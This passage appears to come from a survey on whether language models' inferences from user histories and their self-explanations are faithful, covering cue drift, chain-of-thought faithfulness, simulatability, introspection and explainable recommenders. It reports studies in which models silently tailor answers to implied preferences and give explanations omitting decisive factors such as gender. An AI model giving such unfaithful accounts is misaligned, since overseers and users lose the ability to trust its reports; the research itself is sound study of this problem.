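Suppose, again with made-up figures, that "likes well-known baby brands" scores 0.7 for the shopper and 0.6 with the stand-ins, while "is preparing for a newborn" scores 0.5 and 0.1. The differences are 0.1 and 0.4, so the shopper's own history supports the second statement more, even though its original score was lower.

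A separate small network computes these scores, so they don't show what led to the language model's prediction. An investigator could apply the same idea to the language model by keeping the list of candidate products and replacing the shopper's history with the histories of random customers. If the same monitor still ranked first, the shopper's purchases had little effect on its rank.

Language models seem to be better at identifying which products go together than which people are alike. Hu (2025), in *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, tested dozens of models from the generation of Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini. The best ones put the right answer first in 75% of cases when identifying products that people often buy together, such as an HDMI cable and a USB extension cable, but in only 29% when finding users with similar purchases and 13% when matching users to products.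 The last result is hard to interpret because the right answers came from another network's learned representations.

Hu also reports that the models were generally robust to noisy and fake user profiles. This is an advantage if the noise is irrelevant, but a personalised recommendation that stays the same when the profile is fake may not have depended much on the real profile.

### Adding one sentence about gender or age

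Demographic details can also act as a shortcut, by suggesting what a group tends to like. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested this with up to 600 users from each of two datasets, MovieLens (film ratings) and Last.fm (music listening). For each user, they gave a model a history of 25 items and asked for 30 recommendations. They then repeated the request with one true sentence added, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Other versions stated the user's age group, or both gender and age group.

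Language models often react to harmless changes in wording, so Gan and Dong also wrote three paraphrases of the original instruction that said nothing about the person. For every version, they compared the first 20 recommendations with the original list:

drift = 1 − RBO.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) measures how many items two ranked lists share at each depth, giving more weight to the top. Identical lists have an RBO of 1. If two lists share half their items at every depth, the RBO and the drift are both 0.5.

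The "group shift" shows the direction of the change. It is based on each item's popularity within the user's group minus its popularity among all users, and it is positive when adding the sentence raises the average of this difference across the list.

| Data | Model | Drift after paraphrasing | Drift after adding the sentence | Difference | Group shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
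| Films | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| Films | Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| Music | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.027 | 0.068 |
| Music | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.033 | 0.061 |
| Music | Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.049 | 0.065 |

Adding the sentence changed the lists more than paraphrasing did in all six settings, and always moved them towards the group's favourites. But paraphrasing alone replaced or reordered so much of the lists that most of the change after adding the sentence could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Gan and Dong's preprint gives no confidence intervals for these averages.

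The paraphrases also reword an instruction, whereas the demographic sentence adds a fact. A closer control would add an irrelevant fact in the same form, such as the user's account number. Another would be a minimal pair, with the same history shown once with "female" and once with "male". If the recommendations moved towards women's favourites in the first case and men's in the second, the stated gender would have to be the cause.

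Even then, using the sentence wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. Gender and age can carry some information about taste, and a careful observer would use whatever they add to the 25 items. The models overreacted if the sentence made their recommendations less accurate, but Gan and Dong report accuracy only for the lists produced with the sentence.

### Dependence on a cue and absence of inference

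A model that fails on an altered input may still draw inferences from other inputs. Suppose one recommender only matches the word "crib", while another infers what the person needs from their whole history but relies on the word when it has little else to go on. Both could fail when the word is removed from a history that contains little other evidence.

| History | Matches the word | Infers the need if it can |
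|---|---|---|
| Crib, nappies | Monitor | Monitor |
| "Crib", with everything else deleted | Monitor | Monitor |
| Crib, gift wrapping, a card for an expectant sister | Monitor | No monitor |

The second history shows that the word is enough for both recommenders. Only the third, an ordinary record, distinguishes them. Centaur's success with only key presses is like the second history. It shows that Centaur can predict from patterns in the choices, but not that it relies only on those patterns when the input also describes the trees and the points. Centaur predicts better on intact input, so the text contributes something. It may help Centaur understand the task, or it may supply more surface cues.

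Fitting a simple repetition rule to the same sequences as a baseline would help to interpret Centaur's result with only the choices. If the rule and Centaur score equally, repetition is enough to explain the result in that condition. If Centaur then beats the rule by a wide margin on intact input, particularly just after the payouts change, repetition can't be the whole explanation there.

An altered input may also confuse the model simply because it is strange. One check is to make an equally strange change that leaves the cue and the need intact, such as reformatting the record or inserting irrelevant lines. If performance drops just as much, the missing cue did not cause the original drop. Another control is to train a second copy of the model on records without instructions, so that such records are familiar to it. If this copy predicts as well as the original does with instructions,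 the rest of the record is enough for the task. If it still predicts worse, the instructions contain useful information that the rest of the record lacks.

The strongest controls use unedited records in which the cue doesn't match the person's need, such as purchases by people who have confirmed that they were buying for someone else. The investigator needs many different cases, because a model could get the doll's-house crib right with a rule that "doll" means toys. The investigator can also change the model's internal representation of the need while it processes the same records, and check whether the recommendation changes accordingly, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with travellers' preferences. The text stays the same, so an unusual input can't explain the result, but the altered activations may be unlike any that the model normally produces.

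## Can the model's own account of its inference be trusted?

One can also ask the model why it recommended the baby monitor. This takes a single run, needs no access to the model's internals and produces an answer in plain words. But the explanation may be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached the recommendation.

### Reasoning before an answer and reasons after it

Many current models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes "the shopper is probably expecting" in its chain of thought, that sentence is part of the input when the model goes on to recommend a product. A reason given afterwards can't have affected the recommendation.

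A chain of thought can still be unfaithful. The model might have recommended the monitor regardless of what it wrote about the shopper. Researchers can test this by editing the reasoning, for instance to say that the crib is a gift, and checking whether the recommendation changes. The reasoning might also omit something that mattered, such as the monitor's popularity. Omissions are harder to detect because the missing factor could be anything in the input or the weights.

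A reason given afterwards can be faithful too. While writing it, the model can draw on the activations it computed for the purchase history, and it uses the same weights that produced the recommendation. Both could carry information about what influenced the recommendation. But the model might instead write the reason a person would usually give, which is right only if the model decided in the usual way. People may do the same, giving reasons that fit their existing theories and are accurate when those theories are correct. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) recounts the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people have limited access to the causes of their judgements and report causes that fit such theories.

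There is good evidence that a chain of thought can influence a model's answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several chains of thought about the same case, then sampled several probability estimates from each chain. About half of the variation in the estimates depended on which chain of thought the model was continuing. Only the text differed between these groups of estimates, so it must have caused that part of the variation. The experiment doesn't show whether the text mentioned everything that influenced the estimates.

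Asking a model for a reason can also change its answer. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this as one reason to doubt self-explanations. If a shop's recommender normally names products without comment, and an investigator adds "explain your choice" to the prompt, the explanation describes at best the run that included the request. The investigator should at least check that the recommendation stays the same without it.

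### Planted cues

In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues published the best-known test of self-explanations. They asked models questions with and without a cue that pointed to a particular answer. If the cue made a model switch to that answer but the model's explanation didn't mention the cue, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. They found many such explanations.

This test no longer works well on the strongest models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these models rarely follow the cues, which were typically remarks such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. Researchers therefore can't see whether the models would admit to using one. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

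Researchers also applied the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before every answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that such models often failed to acknowledge hints in their reasoning. In the paper's own experiments, models acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in the answer that a user would read. The results also depended on the grader. One automatic grader rated 69.7% of the explanations as faithful, and another 82.6%.

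The version most relevant to behavioural records is an August preprint, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, in which Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted preferences instead of wrong answers. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the input suggests that the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers conveyed the preference either explicitly, in a short summary, or implicitly, in raw records such as browser history, emails or Slack messages. They placed it either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as when an agent looks something up.

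They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is stricter than checking whether it mentioned the preference. Their main measure is

unverbalised adoption = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision).

In a made-up example, if half of the answers follow the preference and the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning for 40% of those, it is missing for the other 60%. So in 30% of all cases (0.5 × 0.6), someone reading the reasoning would not learn that the model had tailored its answer.

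All 15 open-weight models in the study stated the decision less often when the preference was implicit, and also when it came from a tool result rather than a user message. This second gap ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When the researchers asked 11 of the models which side a record pointed to, each was right more than 80% of the time, so they hadn't simply missed the implicit preferences. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tool results by at most 0.07.

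When a recommender looks up a shopper's history and infers a need from it, the preference is implicit and comes from a tool result. This is the condition in which the reasoning revealed least. But the experiment has weaknesses. Language models graded the texts, and although a second grader confirmed the main findings, it found higher rates of disclosure for every model. Each scenario also had only two sides, so an answer may have matched the preference by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

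A model that mentions a cue didn't necessarily use it. Researchers can change a model's activations so that it acknowledges cues more often, but *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns that this may only make the model think about the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared acknowledgement of a cue with a causal measure based on replacing activations. The correlation was 0.006, but the comparison covered only 30 selected cases, so it doesn't show that the two are unrelated.

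### Comparing the cited reasons with the measured effects

Researchers who plant cues in a question can detect only the influence of the cues they thought to plant. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead measured how much each concept already in a question affected the model's answer, and compared that with how often the model's explanations cited the concept.

In their opening example, two candidates apply for a nursing job. Candidate A is highly intelligent and compassionate, while candidate B enjoys helping people and is good at solving problems. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times who was more qualified, then swapped the candidates' genders and asked again.

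| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Chose A | Chose B | Explanations citing traits or skills | Citing age | Citing gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Man, 54 | Woman, 26 | 26% | 74% | 85% | 62% | 0% |
| Genders swapped | Woman, 54 | Man, 26 | 70% | 30% | 83% | 72% | 0% |

If gender had made no difference, candidate B would have stayed at about 74%. Instead, the model preferred whichever candidate was the woman, and its explanations changed to match. One explanation for the original choice was that only candidate B had problem-solving skills. After the swap, another was that candidate A's age probably gave her more experience. Both are plausible, and anyone who read only the first set of explanations would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

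The general method gives each concept C in a question two scores:

causal effect = average over changed values of C of KL(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

implied effect = share of explanations that cite C as an influence.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For gender in the nursing example, it comes to

0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) = 0.42,

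while the implied effect is 0. The faithfulness of the explanations is the correlation between the two scores across all the concepts in the question. A value near 1 means that the explanations cite the influential concepts and leave out the others.

Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts, rewrite the questions and check which concepts each explanation mentioned. They tested three models on 30 ambiguous questions about social groups and 30 medical exam questions. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 on the social questions and 0.50 on the medical ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 and 0.30, and GPT-4o scored 0.56 and 0.34. The uncertainty is too great to rank the models. GPT-4o's interval on the social questions, for example, runs from 0.24 to 0.86.

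The explanations' omissions are more informative than the scores. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing and never their wealth, although wealth had a much larger causal effect on the answer (0.64, compared with 0.03). When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the model often picked the man who had asked for help with the measurements. They think safety training made it refuse to choose between a rich and a poor man, in which case the explanations omitted a precaution rather than a prejudice.

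The method would have the same problem with redundant purchases as leave-one-out. If the crib's causal effect is 0 because the nappies are enough for the inference, a model that truthfully cited the crib would look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

### Predicting what the model will do next

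Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will respond to similar inputs. Their test has four steps:

1. A model reads a profile and answers a question about it. For instance, it might read about an employee with a low salary who works no overtime, and predict whether she will leave the company soon. It also explains its answer.
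2. An observer, which is another language model, receives the profile, the answer and a second profile that differs in one or two attributes. It predicts the first model's answer for the second profile.
3. The observer predicts again with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the question about the second profile, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The measure is called normalised simulatability gain:

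NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of profiles from health, business and ethics datasets, with five observers. Explanations improved the observers' accuracy for every model. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 4 to 11 percentage points. The NSG was lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, and highest on diabetes diagnoses, at 43%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers vary at random. For Qwen3-32B, even a perfect observer could have reached an NSG of only 78%, compared with the actual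 36%.

Depending on the model, 5–15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one case, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. It had spared the women both times, and its explanation didn't mention gender.

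An explanation can help an observer predict a model's output without describing how the model produced it, because the observer only needs a rule that gives the same answers for similar inputs. Suppose a recommender suggests a baby monitor because a shopper's purchases match the category "baby", but its explanation is that the shopper is expecting a child. An observer who believes this will correctly predict that the recommender won't suggest a monitor to someone who bought only gardening books, even though the explanation is false. To reveal the error, a test would have to include the history of someone who bought baby items as gifts, because the recommender would still suggest a monitor and the observer would predict that it wouldn't.

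An explanation may also help simply by giving common-sense reasons that most models share. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These explanations achieved an NSG of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. Explanations from other models therefore provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though those models had no information about how the first model had reached its answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across all five families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. They may have gained it by examining their own processing or by learning facts about their own behaviour in training.

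Another check is whether an explanation is enough on its own to determine the model's output. In *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath have a model write new inputs that fit its explanation, then test the model on them. For example, if the model's explanation for a fraud alert is that a large payment was made far from the cardholder's home, it should also raise an alert for other such payments. They found the explanations insufficient, even though the model had written the new inputs itself, and larger or more capable models did no better.

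An investigator can also ask the model for the counterfactual directly. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) describe a case in which Llama 2 rejects a job applicant and must then make a small edit to the CV that would reverse its decision. It replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The edit passes the test because the model accepts the new CV in a separate conversation. With Llama 2 70B, such edits were reliable for only one of four tasks, classifying film reviews. These models are now old, but the test still suits the shopper's case. An investigator could ask which purchase would have to change for the monitor to disappear, make that change and run the model again.

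### Asking a model for its decision weights

Testing whether a model's self-explanation is true requires a model whose reasons are known. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created such models by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in size, ceiling height and three other attributes. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the character always chooses the option with the higher weighted total, as the simulated travellers did with flights. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

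The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model actually applied, and asked each model in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlations between the estimated and reported weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used, compared with the intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported, compared with the weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
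| Reports from the original model, without this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row rules out common sense as the explanation. If the models had just guessed that most people like high ceilings, the original versions would have guessed just as well. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their own choices, because they made none in the conversation where they reported the weights. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

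For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine from what they already knew. For these new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

None of this shows that the models examine their own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues note that learning to choose like Macbeth might also teach a model to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) likewise objects that the model may retrieve a fact about itself without monitoring the decision.

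An October preprint addresses this objection. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of different sizes. All of them learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report its preferences. The reports of the 4B and 8B models even ended up negatively correlated with their choices. In a separate run with the 32B model, accurate reporting emerged long after accurate choosing:

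| Stage of training | Weights used, compared with the intended weights | Weights reported, compared with the weights used |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models on these two checkpoints, training each pair on one new character, and estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns of contribution for the two tasks had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, whereas choosing relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. This is some evidence that accurate reports come from the same stored preferences as the choices. However, the two patterns still differ considerably at a similarity of 0.34, and the result comes from one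 narrow task.

Models seem to be much worse at general statements about themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers to abstract questions about their own behaviour had almost no relation to how they behaved in tests, with an average score of 0.04. Models given a record of their past behaviour scored 0.19 at predicting themselves, but an outside analyst with the same record scored 0.28. A recommender's explanation of why it suggested this monitor to this shopper is therefore probably more reliable than its account of how it generally treats parents.

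### Stated and inferred beliefs

An investigator may want to know only how strongly the model believes that the shopper is pregnant. In a September preprint, Smolin and Wilder tested whether asking a model for a probability is enough to find this out. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, predicting the results of social science experiments, and the game Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. For Werewolf, the model read the transcript available to one player and judged whether another player was the werewolf.

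Each model responded to 16 prompts about every case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating or a range, and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to vote a player out. The researchers then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 that could account for all 16 responses. For decisions, the formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)),

where p is the probability of taking the action and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They call z the model's inferred belief.

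For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some responses predicted the others well. They then compared the predictions based on the stated probability alone with those based on all the other responses:

share recovered = (concordance from the stated probability − 0.5) / (concordance from all other responses − 0.5).

Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, and random guessing would score 0.5. For the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief. It recovered much less for weak models, whose responses were also less consistent with one another.

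A strong model's stated probability is therefore a good summary of how the model will act on a question like this. But the investigator can't tell from it which events in the transcript led to the suspicion, and the belief may be wrong. The belief is also inferred from the model's outputs, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues read beliefs from activations. Because different chains of thought lead the same model to different probabilities, the investigator should ask for the probability in the conversation that produced the recommendation, not in a new one.

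### Whether a model can explain itself at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that what a model writes when asked to explain an answer should not be called an explanation. The model produces this text through another series of next-token predictions. A true explanation would refer to the training data, weights or activations that produced the answer, which the model can't do if it has no access to them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may make them more coherent, but the explanation still isn't based on the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

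Sarkar's workshop paper predates most of the experiments above, but several of them support its argument. GPT-3.5 never mentioned gender in the nursing example, and outsiders could write explanations almost as useful as the models' own. The argument also explains why an accurate account doesn't prove self-knowledge, since a model that writes what people usually say will often be right.

The case for trusting a model's account rests on results that plausible guessing can't explain. Macbeth's weights were random, yet the trained models reported them with some accuracy, while the original models didn't. Models' own explanations also had a small but consistent advantage over outsiders' explanations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, even when the training had changed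 only a steering vector.

Sarkar's conclusion depends on a model having no access to how it produced an answer. That premise seems too strong, because later tokens can draw on activations from earlier ones, and Atkinson and colleagues found an overlap between the parts used for choosing and for reporting. Sarkar also wants an explanation to describe the mechanism, while Mayne and colleagues want it to give the criteria behind the decision. A model could truthfully say that gender affected its choice without knowing anything about its weights. Sarkar agrees that self-explanations can help people think critically about an answer. Sarkar proposes that systems offer arguments for and against the answer, with a warning that these don't explain how the model arrived at it.

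Current evidence suggests that a model's explanation of its own inference is a reasonable source of hypotheses but can't confirm them. These explanations are right more often than chance, but they can mislead every observer when people most need them.

### Applying these tests to behavioural sequences

Only two of these experiments gave models something close to a behavioural sequence, and only in some conditions.

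| Study | What the model read | What it had to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Gema and colleagues | Browser history, emails or messages, in the implicit conditions | An answer on a disputed issue |
| Smolin and Wilder | Transcripts of Werewolf, in one of three areas | A judgement about a player's hidden role |
| Mayne and colleagues | A profile with a fixed list of attributes | A prediction about the person, or a moral choice |
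| Matton and colleagues | A short description of people or a patient | A choice between given answers |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Two options with five attributes each | A choice for a character, or the weights behind it |

None of these studies had a model infer a latent need from a long record of purchases, so their accuracy figures don't apply to a shopper with 200 purchases. Gema and colleagues' results suggest that disclosure could be worse in that case, because the need is implicit in the record.

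These methods need adapting to purchase histories. Mayne and colleagues paired existing profiles from their datasets that differed in one or two attributes. Two histories of 200 purchases that differ in only one or two items will rarely lead to different recommendations, so an observer could predict the second recommendation well without any explanation, leaving the NSG almost nothing to measure. The investigator would need minimal pairs whose difference is likely to change the recommendation, such as two histories that differ only in whether a crib goes to the shopper's own address or a sister's. The weights in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues came from training and stayed the same in every conversation, whereas a model has to infer a shopper's needs from the record, so it could be good at reporting one and poor at reporting the other.

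An investigator can test the model's explanation for a single recommendation directly, without relying on averages. If the model suggested the baby monitor because the shopper is expecting a child, as its explanation states, then adding a message in which the shopper says the crib is for a sister should make that suggestion less likely. If the probability doesn't change, either the message didn't affect the model's inference or the suggestion had another cause. Repeating the test with the model's chain of thought visible may show which.

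## Do the explanations shown to users describe what the system did?

Testing an explanation takes extra runs of the model with an altered version of the user's history. A shop that shows "because you are preparing for a new baby" under millions of recommendations can't test every one, so whether its explanations are faithful depends mostly on how the system produces them.

### Where the reason comes from

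| Who writes the explanation | What the writer has to go on | Could it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| The recommending model, before it chooses | The history | Yes, if the choice depends on what it wrote |
| The recommending model, after it chooses | The history, the choice and its own activations | Yes, but nothing ensures it |
| A second model | The history and the choice | Only by coincidence |
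| A second model that also receives attribution scores | Scores calculated from the recommender | Yes, if the scores are right and the text keeps to them |

The first two are self-explanations, which researchers can test by editing the reasoning or the input. Many recommenders can't generate text, so developers add a second model to write the explanations. Zhang, Teng and Gao (2026), in *Sequence-aware Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendation*, built such a system, called SELLER. A small recommender, SASRec, converts a person's history into numbers, another program does the same for the item descriptions, and Llama 2 7B uses both to write why the last item suits the person. Because that item is the one the person actually chose next, whether or not any recommender would have suggested it, SELLER explains the person's choice more than a system's.

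Suppose two shops recommend the same baby monitor to the same shopper. The first inferred that the shopper is pregnant, and the second recommends the monitor to everyone who buys from the category "baby". If a separate model writes the explanations from only the shopper's history and the product, it will write the same one for both shops. An explanation that gives pregnancy as the reason would be wrong for the second shop.

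Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025), in *FIRE*, take the reason from the recommender's own calculation instead:

1. GPT-4.1 mini reads past reviews and lists the needs that people express and the features that they attribute to items. Software groups similar phrases.
2. For each group, the software records how often it occurs in the reviews by a person or of an item, and adds up the ratings that came with it.
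3. XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, uses these figures to predict whether the person's opinion of an item will be positive, neutral or negative.
4. SHAP software calculates how much each figure contributed to the prediction. A language model receives the largest contributions and the prediction, and writes the explanation.

The explanation might be that a hotel has a well-equipped gym and that exercise is important to the guest. If XGBoost had relied on the location instead, the contributions would usually differ and so would the text. But SHAP values can be identical for models that use the same features in different ways, and the language model might add a reason that wasn't among the contributions. This design also explains only XGBoost, so a shop whose recommendations come from a large language model would have to replace that model or find another way to score its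 inputs.

### What the usual scores measure

Most developers of explanation systems never test whether the explanations match the recommender. Sani and colleagues list 20 earlier systems, and developers evaluated 19 of them with BLEU or ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference, often the review the user later wrote about the item.

A review gives the user's opinion after the purchase or visit, so it can't show why a recommender suggested the item beforehand. Systems trained to imitate reviews therefore produce some odd explanations. One explanation for a business on the review site Yelp was "I'm not a big fan of the store", and another for a hotel was "the pool is nice".

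These measures aren't very good at detecting resemblance either. Sani and colleagues compare a sentence about the view from a rooftop bar at sunset with one about watching the sun go down from a top-floor lounge. BLEU gives the pair a score of 0, although the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, gives 0.94 to a scrambled sentence that ends "spacious city view love I".

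Even a perfect measure of how closely two texts resemble each other would not measure faithfulness, because the result would not depend on how the recommender picked the items. Replacing the recommender with any other that picks the same items would leave every score unchanged.

Replacing reviews with better-written references doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues criticise reviews for describing items more than people's reasons for their decisions, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the reference explanations for SELLER. Some of these references name the item's category, such as restaurants, while others give a plausible intent, such as wanting somewhere nearby to eat with the family. On Yelp, SELLER's explanations scored 0.38 on BLEU, compared with 0.32 for the next best system, so they were closer to Claude's. But Claude had no access to the diner's motive or to a recommender's calculation.

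The researchers also tested whether the explanations are useful. They gave another recommender each explanation and the person's history before their last choice, then checked whether it could predict that choice. The table shows how often the correct choice was among its top ten predictions.

| Explanation given to the recommender | Yelp | KuaiRec (short videos) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 19.6% |
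| A random explanation from the training data | 1.6% | 19.6% |
| XRec, the best earlier system | 1.9% | 19.7% |
| SELLER | 2.3% | 21.3% |

The random explanations are a good control because they show that adding arbitrary text hardly helps. But SELLER knew the right item when it wrote the explanation, so an explanation such as "because you like sushi" can help the recommender just by hinting that the answer is a sushi restaurant. A system that printed the item's name would probably do best, even though it would explain nothing.

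SELLER's advantage in resembling the references was larger on KuaiRec, while its advantage in usefulness was larger on Yelp. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an explanation can resemble the references without reflecting how users decide, and that the references may be biased.

Even FIRE's criteria test faithfulness only loosely. Sani and colleagues want explanations to reflect the model's decision, but their list of requirements defines "faithfulness" as having a tone that matches the predicted rating. An enthusiastic explanation of a positive prediction meets this requirement whatever reason it gives.

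### True facts that the user doesn't care about

An explanation can also fail the user even when every fact in it is correct. In *Beyond Factual Correctness*, Wang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who watches warm, light-hearted films. The system recommends a prison drama about hope and redemption, which might suit them, but explains the choice by praising the film's realistic portrayal of suffering. The description is accurate, but it highlights something this user has always avoided.

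Wang and Liu call such explanations preference-inconsistent and separate them from factual errors. Let G be the features that the explanation mentions, I the features that the item really has, and H the features of items that the user liked in the past. Let g(f) be how much the user values feature f. Then

factual error: some f in G is not in I

preference inconsistency: some f in G is not in H, and g(f) is below a threshold τ.

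The second condition allows for new interests, because a feature missing from the user's history is acceptable if the user would value it. Nobody can observe g directly, so Wang and Liu estimate it from the history. Their measure of bad explanations therefore depends on another inference from the user's behaviour, which could be wrong.

Wang and Liu blame the problem on how systems choose their facts. These systems tend to pick widely shared features, which are true of the item but have little to do with the user. Wang and Liu's system, PURE, looks for chains of facts that connect the user's past items to the recommended one. It favours chains that match the user's interests and gives less weight to facts connected to many items. A language model then writes the explanation from the selected chains.

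This should make explanations more convincing, but it could also make them less faithful. Suppose the recommender suggested the drama because it shares a theme of suffering with a film the user once finished. A faithful explanation would mention suffering, and the user would see that the system had made a wrong inference about them. PURE would instead look for a reason the user likes better, which would make the recommendation seem sensible and hide the mistake behind it.

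### Removing the evidence

Some systems require explanations to cite specific evidence, which one can then remove. Sun (2025), in *CIRR*, describes a recommender that retrieves 20 pieces of evidence for each user, such as past purchases and product attributes. A ranking model scores the products using this evidence, and a small language model writes an explanation that cites it by number.

Sun's first measure, evidence coverage, is the share of the retrieved evidence that the explanation cites. CIRR reached 87%, or about 17 of a possible 20 citations, compared with 71% for an ordinary retrieval-based recommender. An explanation that cited everything would get a perfect score, so citing the gardening book would raise the score of the shopper's explanation. Users therefore can't learn from the coverage score which evidence mattered.

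The other measure removes the most important piece of evidence and records the fall in an F1 score for how well explanation and recommendation agree. The fall was 0.82 for CIRR and 0.65 for the retrieval-based recommender. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, but CIRR had practised something very similar. Its training adds the penalty

max(0, 0.2 − [r(all evidence) − r(evidence without d*)]),

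where r is the product's score and d* is the piece of evidence with the largest attention weight. The penalty disappears once removing d* lowers the score by at least 0.2.

The explanation's text doesn't appear in this formula. Training makes the recommendation depend on a particular piece of evidence, but a separate language model writes the explanation of that evidence. The explanation could therefore mention a pregnancy even if the ranking model only associates cribs with monitors. Attention weights are also an unreliable guide to which evidence matters most. Sun chose them for speed and acknowledges that leaving out each piece in turn would be more principled.

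### Preference proofs

An October preprint goes further by testing the stated reason as well as the evidence. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, present PROVE-REC, in which one language model works in two passes. The first pass reads the history and writes a "preference proof", a short list of claims that each cite numbered entries. In their example, the user gave five stars to comfortable headphones (entry 1), two stars to earbuds with a poor battery (entry 2) and five stars to a headset with a clear microphone (entry 3). The proof is

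- prefer comfort [1]
- avoid short battery life [2].

The second pass predicts the next purchase from only the proof and the cited entries. It never receives uncited purchases, such as entry 3, so they can affect the recommendation only through what the first pass wrote. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model can still use the whole history when it answers.

Two tests then check the two links. The first hides the content of a cited entry and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the claim. To allow for the disruption that hiding any entry causes, it compares the result with hiding an uncited entry that has a similar rating and position:

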